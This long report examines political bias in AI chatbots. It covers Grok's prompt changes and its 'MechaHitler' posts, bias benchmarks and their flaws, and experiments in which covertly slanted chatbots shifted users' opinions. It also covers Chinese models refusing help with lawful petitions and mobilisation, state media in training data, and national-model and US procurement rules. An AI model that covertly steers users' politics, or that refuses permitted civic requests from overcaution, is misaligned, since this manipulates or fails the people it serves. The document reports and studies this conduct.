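Within two weeks of its launch in 2023, Grok had disappointed some of its intended audience. It told a user that trans women are real women, and conservatives complained, according to The New Republic's *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, an opinion piece hostile to Musk. Musk blamed "woke nonsense" in Grok's training text, which came from the internet, and said that Grok would improve.

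In May 2025 Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, and started publishing Grok's prompts. The following month Grok told a user that right-wing violence in the United States had been deadlier than left-wing violence, as several studies have found. Musk replied that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and that xAI was working on it.

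xAI changed the prompt again in early July. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported, the new instructions told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. They also allowed "politically incorrect" claims if Grok could support them with facts. When a user asked that month about the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day's version named low birth rates.

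Journalists at *The New York Times* later put 41 political questions to the May version and several July versions of Grok. *The New Republic* reports that by 11 July, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, and left on about a third, mainly those about social issues such as abortion. These changes might have pleased a populist or a libertarian more than a religious traditionalist.

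The July changes also coincided with Grok's worst failure, on 8 July, when its account on X, Musk's social network, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the line about politically incorrect claims. It later apologized and blamed a separate set of instructions, active for about 16 hours, which included telling Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to fear offending people. If that explanation is right, Grok was partly copying extremist users. Either way, instructions about attitude are risky because they apply to every subject, including ones their writer didn't consider.

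### The Washington Post test

Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested whether products sold as conservative actually give conservative answers. For *The Washington Post*, he put 30 political questions from an earlier academic study to six models. A system prompt limited each answer to 30 words at the reading level of an American ninth-grader, who is about 14. One reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning argument or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the shares:

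| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

As a check, Schaul asked every question five times and had an OpenAI model code the answers. The model's coding matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the shares stayed fairly stable. These checks make it less likely that the result was a fluke or that the reporter coded carelessly, but they don't show that the categories were good.

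The article also states that Arya gave a left-leaning argument 12 times more often than a right-leaning one, and other outlets repeated the figure, but the published shares don't give that ratio. With 30 questions, 50% is 15 answers and 3% is one answer, so purely left-leaning answers outnumbered purely right-leaning ones by 15 to 1. If the 14 two-sided answers count for both sides, left-leaning arguments appeared in 29 answers and right-leaning ones in 15, or about 2 to 1. The figure of 12 may come from the repeated questions, but the article doesn't explain it. Any ratio based on one answer is unreliable, since a second right-leaning answer in place of a two-sided one would have halved the 15-to-1 ratio to 7.5 to 1.

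Mediaite describes Grok and Gemini as by far the most balanced models, but they were balanced in different ways. Gemini nearly always gave both sides, while Grok took one side in 73% of its answers, and which side it took depended on the question.

### How much depends on the question and the prompt

In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critic on the forum LessWrong repeated the Post test with two of the models, then changed its conditions. With the original prompt, GPT-5.5 again gave only left-leaning arguments about 80% of the time. The share fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any system prompt. It fell to 15.8% when the critic then kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. For Claude Opus 4.8 it fell from 38% to zero.

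One of the excluded questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The test codes "yes" as right-leaning, though most Republicans would disagree with that answer. The critic also objects that the test counts scepticism about tariffs as left-leaning. A libertarian would give the same sceptical answer and consider it conservative, so some of Arya's 15 "left-leaning" answers may be positions that some conservatives hold and others reject.

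An answer can give both sides and still favor one, however. When the critic had stronger models grade the remaining answers more strictly, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers still showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. The Post's number therefore seems too high as a measure of one-sidedness in ordinary use, but its finding that GPT-5.5 leans left still holds.

The critic didn't retest Arya or Grok, and their results may depend more on how the Post reached the models than on the word limit. Schaul used an API, which lets software query a model directly, and supplied his own system prompt. If a company sets its chatbot's politics mainly through the app's system prompt, a test like this could miss much of them. A company can also add hidden instructions to its API, so it is unclear how much of Arya's or Grok's usual prompt was missing.

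### Other verdicts on Arya and Grok

Brookings, an American think tank, tested the chatbots that users see, and Arya's results were very different. The researchers gave seven chatbots the Political Compass Test and a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz that sorts Americans into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". They asked each question three times in new chats, pressed chatbots that refused to answer, and used the most frequent answer. Arya was in the most right-wing group on the Pew quiz and was the most conservative chatbot on both axes of the Political Compass. When asked to rate the parties out of 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly all the others gave both 50 or declined.

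Arya was also unreliable. Its answers differed between attempts on 42.5% of the questions, and it sometimes garbled the options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". Taking the most frequent answer hides this inconsistency, but a user who asks the same question twice may get different answers.

Truth Search, despite its conservative sources, scored as liberal on both axes of the Political Compass and as "outsider left" on the Pew quiz. Grok scored clearly further right on the Political Compass than it had before, but the Pew quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". The two quizzes ask about different issues, and Pew's also asks how people feel about the parties. A chatbot that won't express such feelings may be placed in a group whose members it doesn't otherwise resemble.

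*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) replaced quiz questions with role-play. It tested eight models in 20 scenarios, such as a city becoming a sanctuary for migrants. Each scenario had four stages, each pressing the model harder than the last to take a position. In one scenario, AI cameras reduce crime, but then the police falsely flag the model's character as a suspect, and the model has to say what it sacrificed and whether that was worth it.

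Three judge models rated how strongly each response showed ten traits, from 0 to 20. The researchers subtracted 10 from each rating, multiplied the result by a positive weight for traits they considered left-wing or a negative one for traits they considered right-wing, and added up the results. Totals can range from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven models averaged between about +25 and +39. Grok 4.1 averaged −7.8, the only score on the right, but its results varied so much between scenarios that the difference from zero was not statistically significant. The paper also gives Grok's score as −22.7 in one place and −17.8 in another, without explaining the difference.

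The choice of traits partly determines this result. "Moral certainty" counts as right-wing and "nuanced pragmatism" as left-wing, so a socialist who argues with certainty would score further to the right for it. In the version where Grok scored −17.8, moral certainty accounts for −7.9 of that score, and nuanced pragmatism accounts for 6.8 of Claude's 27.6. About a third of the gap between Grok and Claude therefore comes from how they argue rather than what they favour. The judges also gave a deliberately balanced response an average of +15.5, which suggests that the scale's zero is some way to the right of neutral.

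Grok still took more conservative positions than most of the other models on several issues. It opposed a $25 minimum wage, a carbon tax and a halfway house in the neighbourhood. But nearly every model opposed teaching gender theory in elementary schools, so that issue doesn't distinguish Grok from the rest.

Grok gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers, as it had in the Post test, when Aldahoul and colleagues asked it real users' political questions. Judges rated 20.4% of the answers from Grok 4.1 Fast as liberal and 13.4% as conservative. Its conservative share was by far the highest of the models tested, and only Mistral Large 3 gave fewer neutral answers. Grok leaned conservative on war and surveillance, and liberal on criminal justice and economic systems.

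These verdicts can all be accurate. Grok's answers tend to favor one side, but which side depends on the subject, so a test with more questions about surveillance or the minimum wage will place it further right than one with more about prisons. Arya's results are harder to reconcile. Its maker may have changed the model between the two tests, the app may include instructions that the API doesn't, or Arya may pick the conservative option on a quiz but give milder answers to open-ended questions.

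### Why the steering is uneven

Roose's *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here* reports that Musk has said liberal bias is "tough to remove, because there is so much woke content on the internet". The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* similarly suggests that Grok's developers used the same training data as other companies, or even other chatbots' outputs. Such overlap in training data would explain why partisan chatbots resemble ordinary ones wherever their makers haven't intervened.

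Web text is probably only part of the cause. Ceron and colleagues found a left lean before post-training, but post-training seems to strengthen it. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions and found that the base models were mostly near the political centre, while the post-trained versions were all close to strong Democrats. A company that starts with somebody else's post-trained chatbot inherits the effects of that post-training.

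The people who judge answers during post-training could be one source of chatbots' left-leaning answers. Communications of the ACM describes a study of three reward models, programs that learn from human judgments to score a chatbot's answers. The models were tested on more than 13,000 political statements and scored left-leaning ones higher. The researchers suspected that the subjective human judgments caused this. A conservative group that used such a reward model to train its chatbot could be rewarding the answers it wanted to remove.

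The simpler explanation for Truth Search is that the intervention was shallow, since the developers seem to have changed little besides the sources. But a prompt can have a large effect, as the label "right-authoritarian" did in Bernardelle and colleagues' tests. A company that wanted to could probably build a chatbot that is much more uniformly right-wing than Grok, at least on quizzes.

Grok's answers about transgender people also show that a developer can move a model on a chosen subject. In the Post test, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on trans rights, which matches Musk's public position, and The Decoder infers that someone intervened deliberately. The match alone is weak evidence, because a third of Grok's answers overall were purely right-leaning. The speed of earlier changes is stronger evidence. The New Republic reports that over a few days in July 2025, Grok went from saying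 that many experts view gender as a spectrum to saying "If we're talking science, it's two." The text of the internet didn't change that week, so xAI very likely changed Grok's instructions or training.

Correcting one answer doesn't give a model a consistent ideology. Grok moved left on abortion while it was moving right on gender and the economy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Roose that controlling the many subtle answers a model gives under pressure is still a leading-edge technical problem. An owner can have an answer he dislikes fixed, but a "conservative" chatbot built this way will reflect his views only on the subjects he happens to notice, and the general model's defaults on everything else.

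### What one-sided chatbots do to people's opinions

For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues recruited 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. They randomly assigned each person to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. All three ran on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with hidden instructions added to each message. None of the participants knew that a chatbot might be biased.

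Each participant gave an opinion on two obscure subjects, discussed them with the chatbot, and then answered again. One subject, such as covenant marriage (which is harder to end than ordinary marriage), usually appeals to conservatives, and the other, such as a 1900 law on the wildlife trade, usually appeals to liberals. Most participants began by asking the chatbot to explain the subject.

Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift towards the conservative position on the conservative subject as Democrats who used the neutral one. On the liberal subject, people from both parties who used the conservative chatbot had about four times the odds of such a shift as those who used the neutral one. The liberal chatbot made both parties less favourable to the conservative subject. It had no more effect than the neutral chatbot on views of the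 liberal subject, apparently because the neutral chatbot had already made people more favourable to that subject.

In another task, participants acted as mayor and divided money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They submitted a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and revised it. After talking with the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Nearly half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion.

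The liberal and conservative chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, but they emphasised different aspects of the subject. The conservative one talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one talked about fairness and vulnerable residents. A user checking for false statements could easily miss this kind of bias.

Noticing the bias didn't seem to reduce its effect. About 54% of the people with a biased chatbot recognised that it was biased, and Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between how far these people and the others shifted. People who said they knew more about AI than average shifted somewhat less in a few comparisons, only one of which was clearly significant. People weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias or to know more about AI, and the groups were small, so either could still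 have a modest benefit. The experiment didn't test whether warning people in advance would help.

Aldahoul and colleagues ran a larger experiment with newer models and more familiar issues. Their 1,523 American participants considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, participants said whether they supported it, either right away or after a three-minute conversation with a model. The researchers instructed some models to argue for one side. They instructed others only to stay on the subject, but chose these models because their earlier answers on it had leaned clearly left or right.

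Models told to argue a side moved people towards it by 10.6 percentage points more than unsteered models did. The unsteered models had no detectable effect (an estimated −0.2 points). A model's ordinary lean may therefore affect its users' opinions less than the debate over bias suggests, at least in a short conversation about an issue they already know. Interest in politics and news reading made no difference. Neither did familiarity with language models, which weakens the hope that teaching people about AI would protect them.

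*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) reports that some voters' views changed after they discussed the presidential candidates with models that had not been told to take a side, though most of the models leaned towards Joe Biden. Of 312 Trump supporters, 58 became less favourable to Trump, by an average of 16.4 points on a 100-point scale. Another 15 became more favourable, by an average of 10.4 points, and many of them complained that the model was pro-Biden. If nobody else moved, the average change across all 312 was about 2.5 points against Trump. These before-and-after figures don't show how many people would have shifted without the conversation.

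Fisher et al. and Aldahoul et al. both measured opinions straight after the conversation, so the effects may fade. They also hid the chatbot's politics, whereas a person who opens Arya has usually chosen a conservative product. That person might discount what it says or trust it more, and probably agrees with much of it already. A chatbot can still influence people who agree with it. Republicans in the 2024 experiment barely changed their minds about covenant marriage and similar subjects after talking with the conservative chatbot, but they changed their city budgets in the direction it favoured.

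## Governments that require models to express national values

Someone who dislikes Arya's politics can switch to another chatbot, but switching is much harder when a government limits what every public chatbot in the country may answer, as China's does. Other governments fund national models, some mainly to serve neglected languages and others also to promote particular values. A government can also influence models built abroad through the news its state media publish online.

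### China's rules, from the law to the test questions

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses such a service to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It also prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a university that builds a model only for its own research is exempt.

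The Communist Party announced twelve core socialist values in 2012: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. Few people would reject the list, because it leaves open what the words mean. A Chinese liberal may take "democracy" to mean competitive elections, while the Party uses the word for a system that the Party leads.

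Article 17 requires a company to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before releasing a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, 238 services completed this filing in 2024. The regulator also checks services after release. In a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and the company 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive content.

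The detailed tests are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and appears to be the current version. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its stated purpose includes supporting the filing process, so a company that wants approval has good reason to follow it. It asks a company to do the following:

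1. **Check each data source.** If more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy", the company must not use the source.
2. **Filter the training data.** Assessors then read at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
3. **Keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords.** The company updates it every week.
4. **Test the answers.** The company writes at least 2,000 test questions and updates them monthly. Assessors try at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks.
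5. **Test the refusals.** The company writes 500 or more questions that the model should refuse and 500 or more that it should answer. Assessors try at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

The standard lists 31 risks and classes eight of them as violations of socialist core values. The eight include subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, pornography, "false and harmful information" and anything else the law prohibits. In practice, the standard defines socialist core values mostly by what a model must not say, since none of the eight requires a model to argue for values such as equality or friendship.

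The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a company can't pass by having its chatbot refuse all political questions. The chatbot has to discuss the political system without harming the nation's image, and repeating the official account is probably the safest way to do that.

It is unclear how strictly officials apply these requirements. The standard's American translators question whether China can enforce the more demanding parts while its companies compete so fiercely. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, which must pass the standard's tests, helped to draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

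### How Chinese models answer

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. They took the questions from human rights reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that China had censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The models from outside China refused 0% to 2.8% of the time.

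Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. But the rate for Baichuan, another Chinese model, was only about 8%, so inaccuracy doesn't separate Chinese and foreign models as clearly as refusal does.

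Chinese training text could explain some of the refusals, but Pan and Xu give two reasons to doubt that it explains all of them. The difference in refusals between Chinese and foreign models was much larger than the difference between Chinese and English prompts to the same model. The difference between Chinese and foreign models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, whose version predated the Measures, refused least of the Chinese models, which is consistent with regulation having an effect. But ChatGLM also came from a university, and three of the four Chinese models date from 2023.

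*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a more controlled comparison. Its requests were for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Only the city names and the word for the government changed, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The table shows how often the models refused the requests in English.

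| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The requests in the first row differed only in the place they concerned, so general caution can't explain the result. Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused the same help for Chinese cities. The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, but the pattern was far stronger in the Chinese developers' models.

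Political scientists have found that Chinese censors often tolerate criticism of the government but suppress posts that could bring people together to act. The Chinese models showed some of this pattern. They refused 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion and 59.7% of requests for help mobilising people. They refused 53.7% of these mobilisation requests even when the planned activity supported the government.

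The models were also stricter than that account of censorship would predict, refusing 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese models to classify such requests instead of fulfilling them, three did so and correctly labelled 95.2% of the criticism as involving no mobilisation. Developers may have made the models overcautious because they could face worse consequences for a forbidden answer than for an unnecessary refusal, though the experiment can't establish this.

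### Chinese prompts, English prompts and hosted services

Counting only refusals leaves out the political requests that models deflect, which are more common in Chinese. In Liu and colleagues' test, the Chinese models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, for instance by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. The gap in outright refusals between requests about China and requests about a foreign country was about 62 percentage points in English and about 20 in Chinese. Counting deflections as refusals widened the gap in Chinese, but it was still smaller than in English.

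A model can also answer every question but leave out what the user wanted to know. For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers read four models' answers in Chinese to 32 politically sensitive questions. They judged that 94% of Qwen's answers and 78% of DeepSeek's used the Communist Party's propaganda framing. GLM-Z1 gave accurate and detailed answers to all 32 questions in English, but in Chinese it refused those about the Tiananmen killings, censorship and Hong Kong. It evidently had the information, so a gap in its training text can't explain the refusals.

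Some restrictions are part of the hosted service, while others are trained into the model. In January 2025, users of DeepSeek's app saw it begin to answer sensitive questions and then replace the text with a refusal, which suggests that a separate filter was checking the output. Running the open weights on another computer avoids such a filter, but not any restrictions the model learned in training.

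China's standard requires companies to screen users' messages with keywords or classifiers, and to suspend people who repeatedly enter forbidden content. It also applies the 90% test to the model's original output, before any filter has altered it. A company that follows the standard therefore has to train some of the restrictions into the model's weights, and anyone abroad who builds on those weights may inherit those restrictions.

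Researchers have not yet measured well how much censorship comes from providers and how much from the models themselves. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by the provider as refusals, so their 86% figure may overstate what the Chinese models do on their own. Their open-weight results are weak evidence because they combine one Chinese model with one American one. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) distinguishes censorship by a provider from refusal by a model. It tested 19 models on 50 true claims that are critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the 1989 protests. For ten of the models, the compliance rate on these claims was less than 10 percentage points below the rate on harmless political claims. Claude Opus 5 complied more often on the claims about China (83%) than on the harmless ones (70%).

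Hosted products elsewhere also have filters. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures and found that the public version of Google's Gemini refused especially often because of its safety filters.

### National models in five other countries

A government may fund a model to give its citizens a chatbot that works well in their language, or to give them one that expresses certain values. These aims are easy to confuse, but a model can interpret Tamil idioms correctly without promoting any particular view of marriage.

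India's programme is mostly about language and computing power. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 and the next year chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national model. India's constitution lists 22 languages, and the web contains little text in many of them. The government dealt with political content separately, advising companies in March 2024 to make sure their models didn't threaten the integrity of elections. It also told them to get permission before releasing unreliable models, but dropped that requirement two weeks later.

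In the United Arab Emirates, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon in 2023. It had trained the model mainly on English and other European languages, and it released an Arabic version only in 2025. Jais, which the Abu Dhabi company G42 built with a state-funded university, was an Arabic and English model from the start. Both projects presented their Arabic models chiefly as a way to address the shortage of good Arabic technology.

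When Singapore's government announced a S$70 million language-model programme in 2023, it pointed to Southeast Asia's languages and argued that the region's values and norms differ from those of the Western countries where most models originate. The resulting models, called SEA-LION, serve a region that includes countries with Muslim, Buddhist and Catholic majorities, so there is no single set of regional values for them to express. AI Singapore, the national programme that develops them, has built versions on American models and, in 2025, on Alibaba's Qwen. A version built on Qwen could answer questions about China the way Qwen does unless further training changes this.

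Saudi Arabia makes the most explicit religious claim of the five. Its data and AI authority started developing the ALLaM models, and the 2024 paper describing them is largely about language. The developers added Arabic vocabulary to Meta's Llama 2 and trained it on Arabic and English while preserving its ability in English. In August 2025, HUMAIN, a company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, launched HUMAIN Chat on a later ALLaM model. It advertised the chatbot's command of Arabic dialects and its grounding in Islamic culture and values. Arabic speakers can easily test the dialect claim, but testing the claim about Islamic culture and values requires deciding which Muslims should judge the answers.

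In 2022, Russian President Vladimir Putin signed a decree listing "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", including patriotism, a strong family, collectivism and human rights. In 2023, he complained that Western AI systems ignore or "cancel" Russian culture. Sber, a majority state-owned bank, develops the GigaChat model, while a private company develops YandexGPT. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* found that both models refused to answer very often in Russian. These refusals don't show that the models express the decree's values, and the study also counted some cases in which a model only failed to identify the person it was asked about.

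There is little evidence on whether national models hold the values their sponsors want. The closest comparison may be *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, in which 19 models described 3,991 political figures. Models from Arab countries, China, Russia and the West differed in how favourably they described these figures. Chinese models for the domestic market also differed from those for international users. But how favourably a model describes politicians is a poor measure of whether it holds Islamic or traditional values.

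### State media in models built elsewhere

State media publish a great deal, usually for free, so web crawls can easily collect their articles. Waight and colleagues traced the effect on models in six steps, five of them about China.

The researchers began with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. They then searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for documents that shared long passages with these articles. They found 3.1 million, which is 1.64% of the Chinese documents and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a filter that blocked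 official sites would have missed most of them.

Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so the researchers looked for signs that the models had been trained on the state's articles. They gave the models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from those articles. The models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

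In the third step, the researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They further pretrained Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese, on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or general Chinese web text containing neither. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, nearly 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. All three sets had some effect, but scripted news had the largest. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles said it was a democracy, while the one trained on general web text said it was an autocracy.

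This comparison is the strongest part of the study because it separates the effect of the government's text from the effect of Chinese text in general. It can't show how large the effect is in commercial models, because developers train those on far more data and in a different way.

Nine human assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English. The answers had been translated into one language, and the assistants did not know which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50%. A similar difference appeared in other commercial models' answers when a language model judged them, and in answers to questions that real users had asked.

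The last step, the cross-national audit, covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Answers in that language were more favourable to the government than answers in English in countries with less press freedom. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages differed little, or those in the main language were slightly more critical. Countries such as Turkmenistan and Norway differ in many ways besides state media, so the pattern alone proves little about its influence. The Chinese experiments make the state media explanation more plausible. The researchers also repeated three of the six studies with newer models and found similar results.

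Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted state media in FineWeb, another large collection of training text. In English, state media fell from 0.36% of pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025, but the share of those pages from government-controlled outlets, rather than independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, rose from 39% to 93%. Much of the recent rise happened because independent publishers stopped letting crawlers collect their pages. This effort to protect journalism from AI companies may have left relatively more propaganda in the text used to train models.

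These figures depend on another contested label, "state-controlled". For every year, Li and colleagues used a 2025 classification that counts Voice of America and its sister stations as state-controlled. With the 2022 classification, the rise was from 33% to 82%.

State media supplied a much larger share of the pages in languages with little text online, including 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. Norwegian Nynorsk had a similar share, 7.7%, but none of it came from controlled outlets. Where outlets are controlled, a developer who wants only to support the language may bring in the government's values with the text.

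Governments can also influence a model's answers through the documents it retrieves. When Li and colleagues gave models state media articles about disputed territories, the answers moved towards the publishing country's claims. Articles in English, which governments write mainly for foreigners, had the strongest effect. *TildeOpen LLM* cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a Russian propaganda network about a third of the time. It justifies its own filtering partly by citing a Latvian regulator's list of restricted Russian media sites. That may be a reasonable precaution, but it also lets a government body influence which sources count as propaganda.

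### Whose national values?

A government that defines "socialist" values for a chatbot also takes sides among people who call themselves socialists. In 2018 Chinese police detained Marxist students who had supported workers trying to form a union at Jasic, a manufacturer in Shenzhen. The students appealed to the same tradition as the Party. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a Chinese chatbot today would probably refuse to help someone like them organise workers, although that is clearly a socialist request.

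"Islamic" values raise the same problem in Saudi Arabia. The country has a Shia minority, and its Sunni majority disagrees about music, dress and women's work. The government's version isn't always the strictest. It has encouraged women to take jobs as part of its economic plans, so a chatbot that followed official policy might advise a mother of small children to work, while a conservative preacher would tell her to stay at home. Both could cite Islamic sources. HUMAIN could show whose version its chatbot uses by comparing its answers with those of several groups of Saudi Muslims, including Shia Muslims.

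The argument for letting governments shape models anyway starts from self-determination. Article 1 of the two main United Nations human rights covenants, adopted in 1966, gives all peoples the right to "freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". When a country's citizens rely on foreign chatbots, they use models with values that nobody there chose, made by companies that its voters can't remove. Companies may also never invest enough in models for a small language. On this view, a national model is like a national broadcaster or a school curriculum, and its values don't have to satisfy every citizen.

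This is a good argument for funding models and teaching them about local life. It is a weaker argument for controlling every model, because the covenants give the right to peoples, and a government can misrepresent its people. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997), when some Asian leaders were defending strict government as part of their region's culture. He replied that Asian traditions contain arguments for freedom and tolerance as well as for order, and that officials have no special authority to say which are authentic.

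Minorities and dissidents can appeal to other articles of the covenant on civil and political rights. Article 27 protects the right of minorities to enjoy their culture, practise their religion and use their language. Article 19 protects everyone's freedom to seek information "regardless of frontiers". China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. A Uyghur speaker could reasonably want a chatbot in her own language and also want an account of Xinjiang that doesn't come from the government. A national model might answer in Uyghur without giving her that account.

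Governments can reply that every country restricts some speech and that foreign chatbots refuse requests too. Germany bans Holocaust denial, and few people call that an attack on German culture. But Germans can publicly criticise that law and vote for parties that would change it. A Chinese citizen who thinks the government has misunderstood socialism has no comparable way to change the test questions.

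In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the philosopher Will Kymlicka defends "external protections", which shield a group from outsiders' decisions, and mostly rejects "internal restrictions", which a group uses to stop its own members from questioning its customs. He was writing about minorities within liberal states, but the distinction is useful here too. Paying for an Arabic or Tamil model resembles an external protection, while a rule that makes a chatbot refuse to help a citizen write a petition to her government is an internal restriction.

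Much then depends on whether people can use a different model. A Singaporean who finds SEA-LION's answers too conservative can use ChatGPT instead. China has blocked ChatGPT since early 2023, and the domestic services that replace it must all follow the same rules.

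## The United States' rule that federal models be ideologically neutral

China's rules cover every public chatbot in the country. The United States' rule covers only the models federal agencies buy, and it requires those models to be neutral. In little more than a year, federal officials have written several different versions of neutrality into orders and contracts. So although hardly anyone objects to neutrality as such, its meaning is open to dispute, like that of "conservative" or "Christian".

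### The order and the memorandum

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order allows agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

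The neutrality principle also forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet this requirement by disclosing its system prompt or similar documents. An agency could therefore argue that the order lets it buy a model with a conservative or feminist slant if the vendor discloses it, though another agency could reply that such a model still isn't a neutral tool.

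That December, Russell Vought, who heads the White House's Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to carry out the order. His memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires them to put the two principles into every new contract for a language model, and into existing contracts where practicable. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum expires after two years unless the office decides otherwise.

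Agencies must ask every vendor for at least four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, which often covers training, risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency can ask for more information, including system prompts, content filters and bias test results, if its planned use calls for it. It can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with another government's rules, which would reveal adjustments made for China's standard. Vought advised agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights where possible.

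The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, points out that the memorandum doesn't ban any particular model and mainly requires disclosure. But an agency can end the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation, and under Trump's order the vendor then pays for the model's removal. The memorandum exempts national security systems and doesn't require agencies to apply it to free open-source models.

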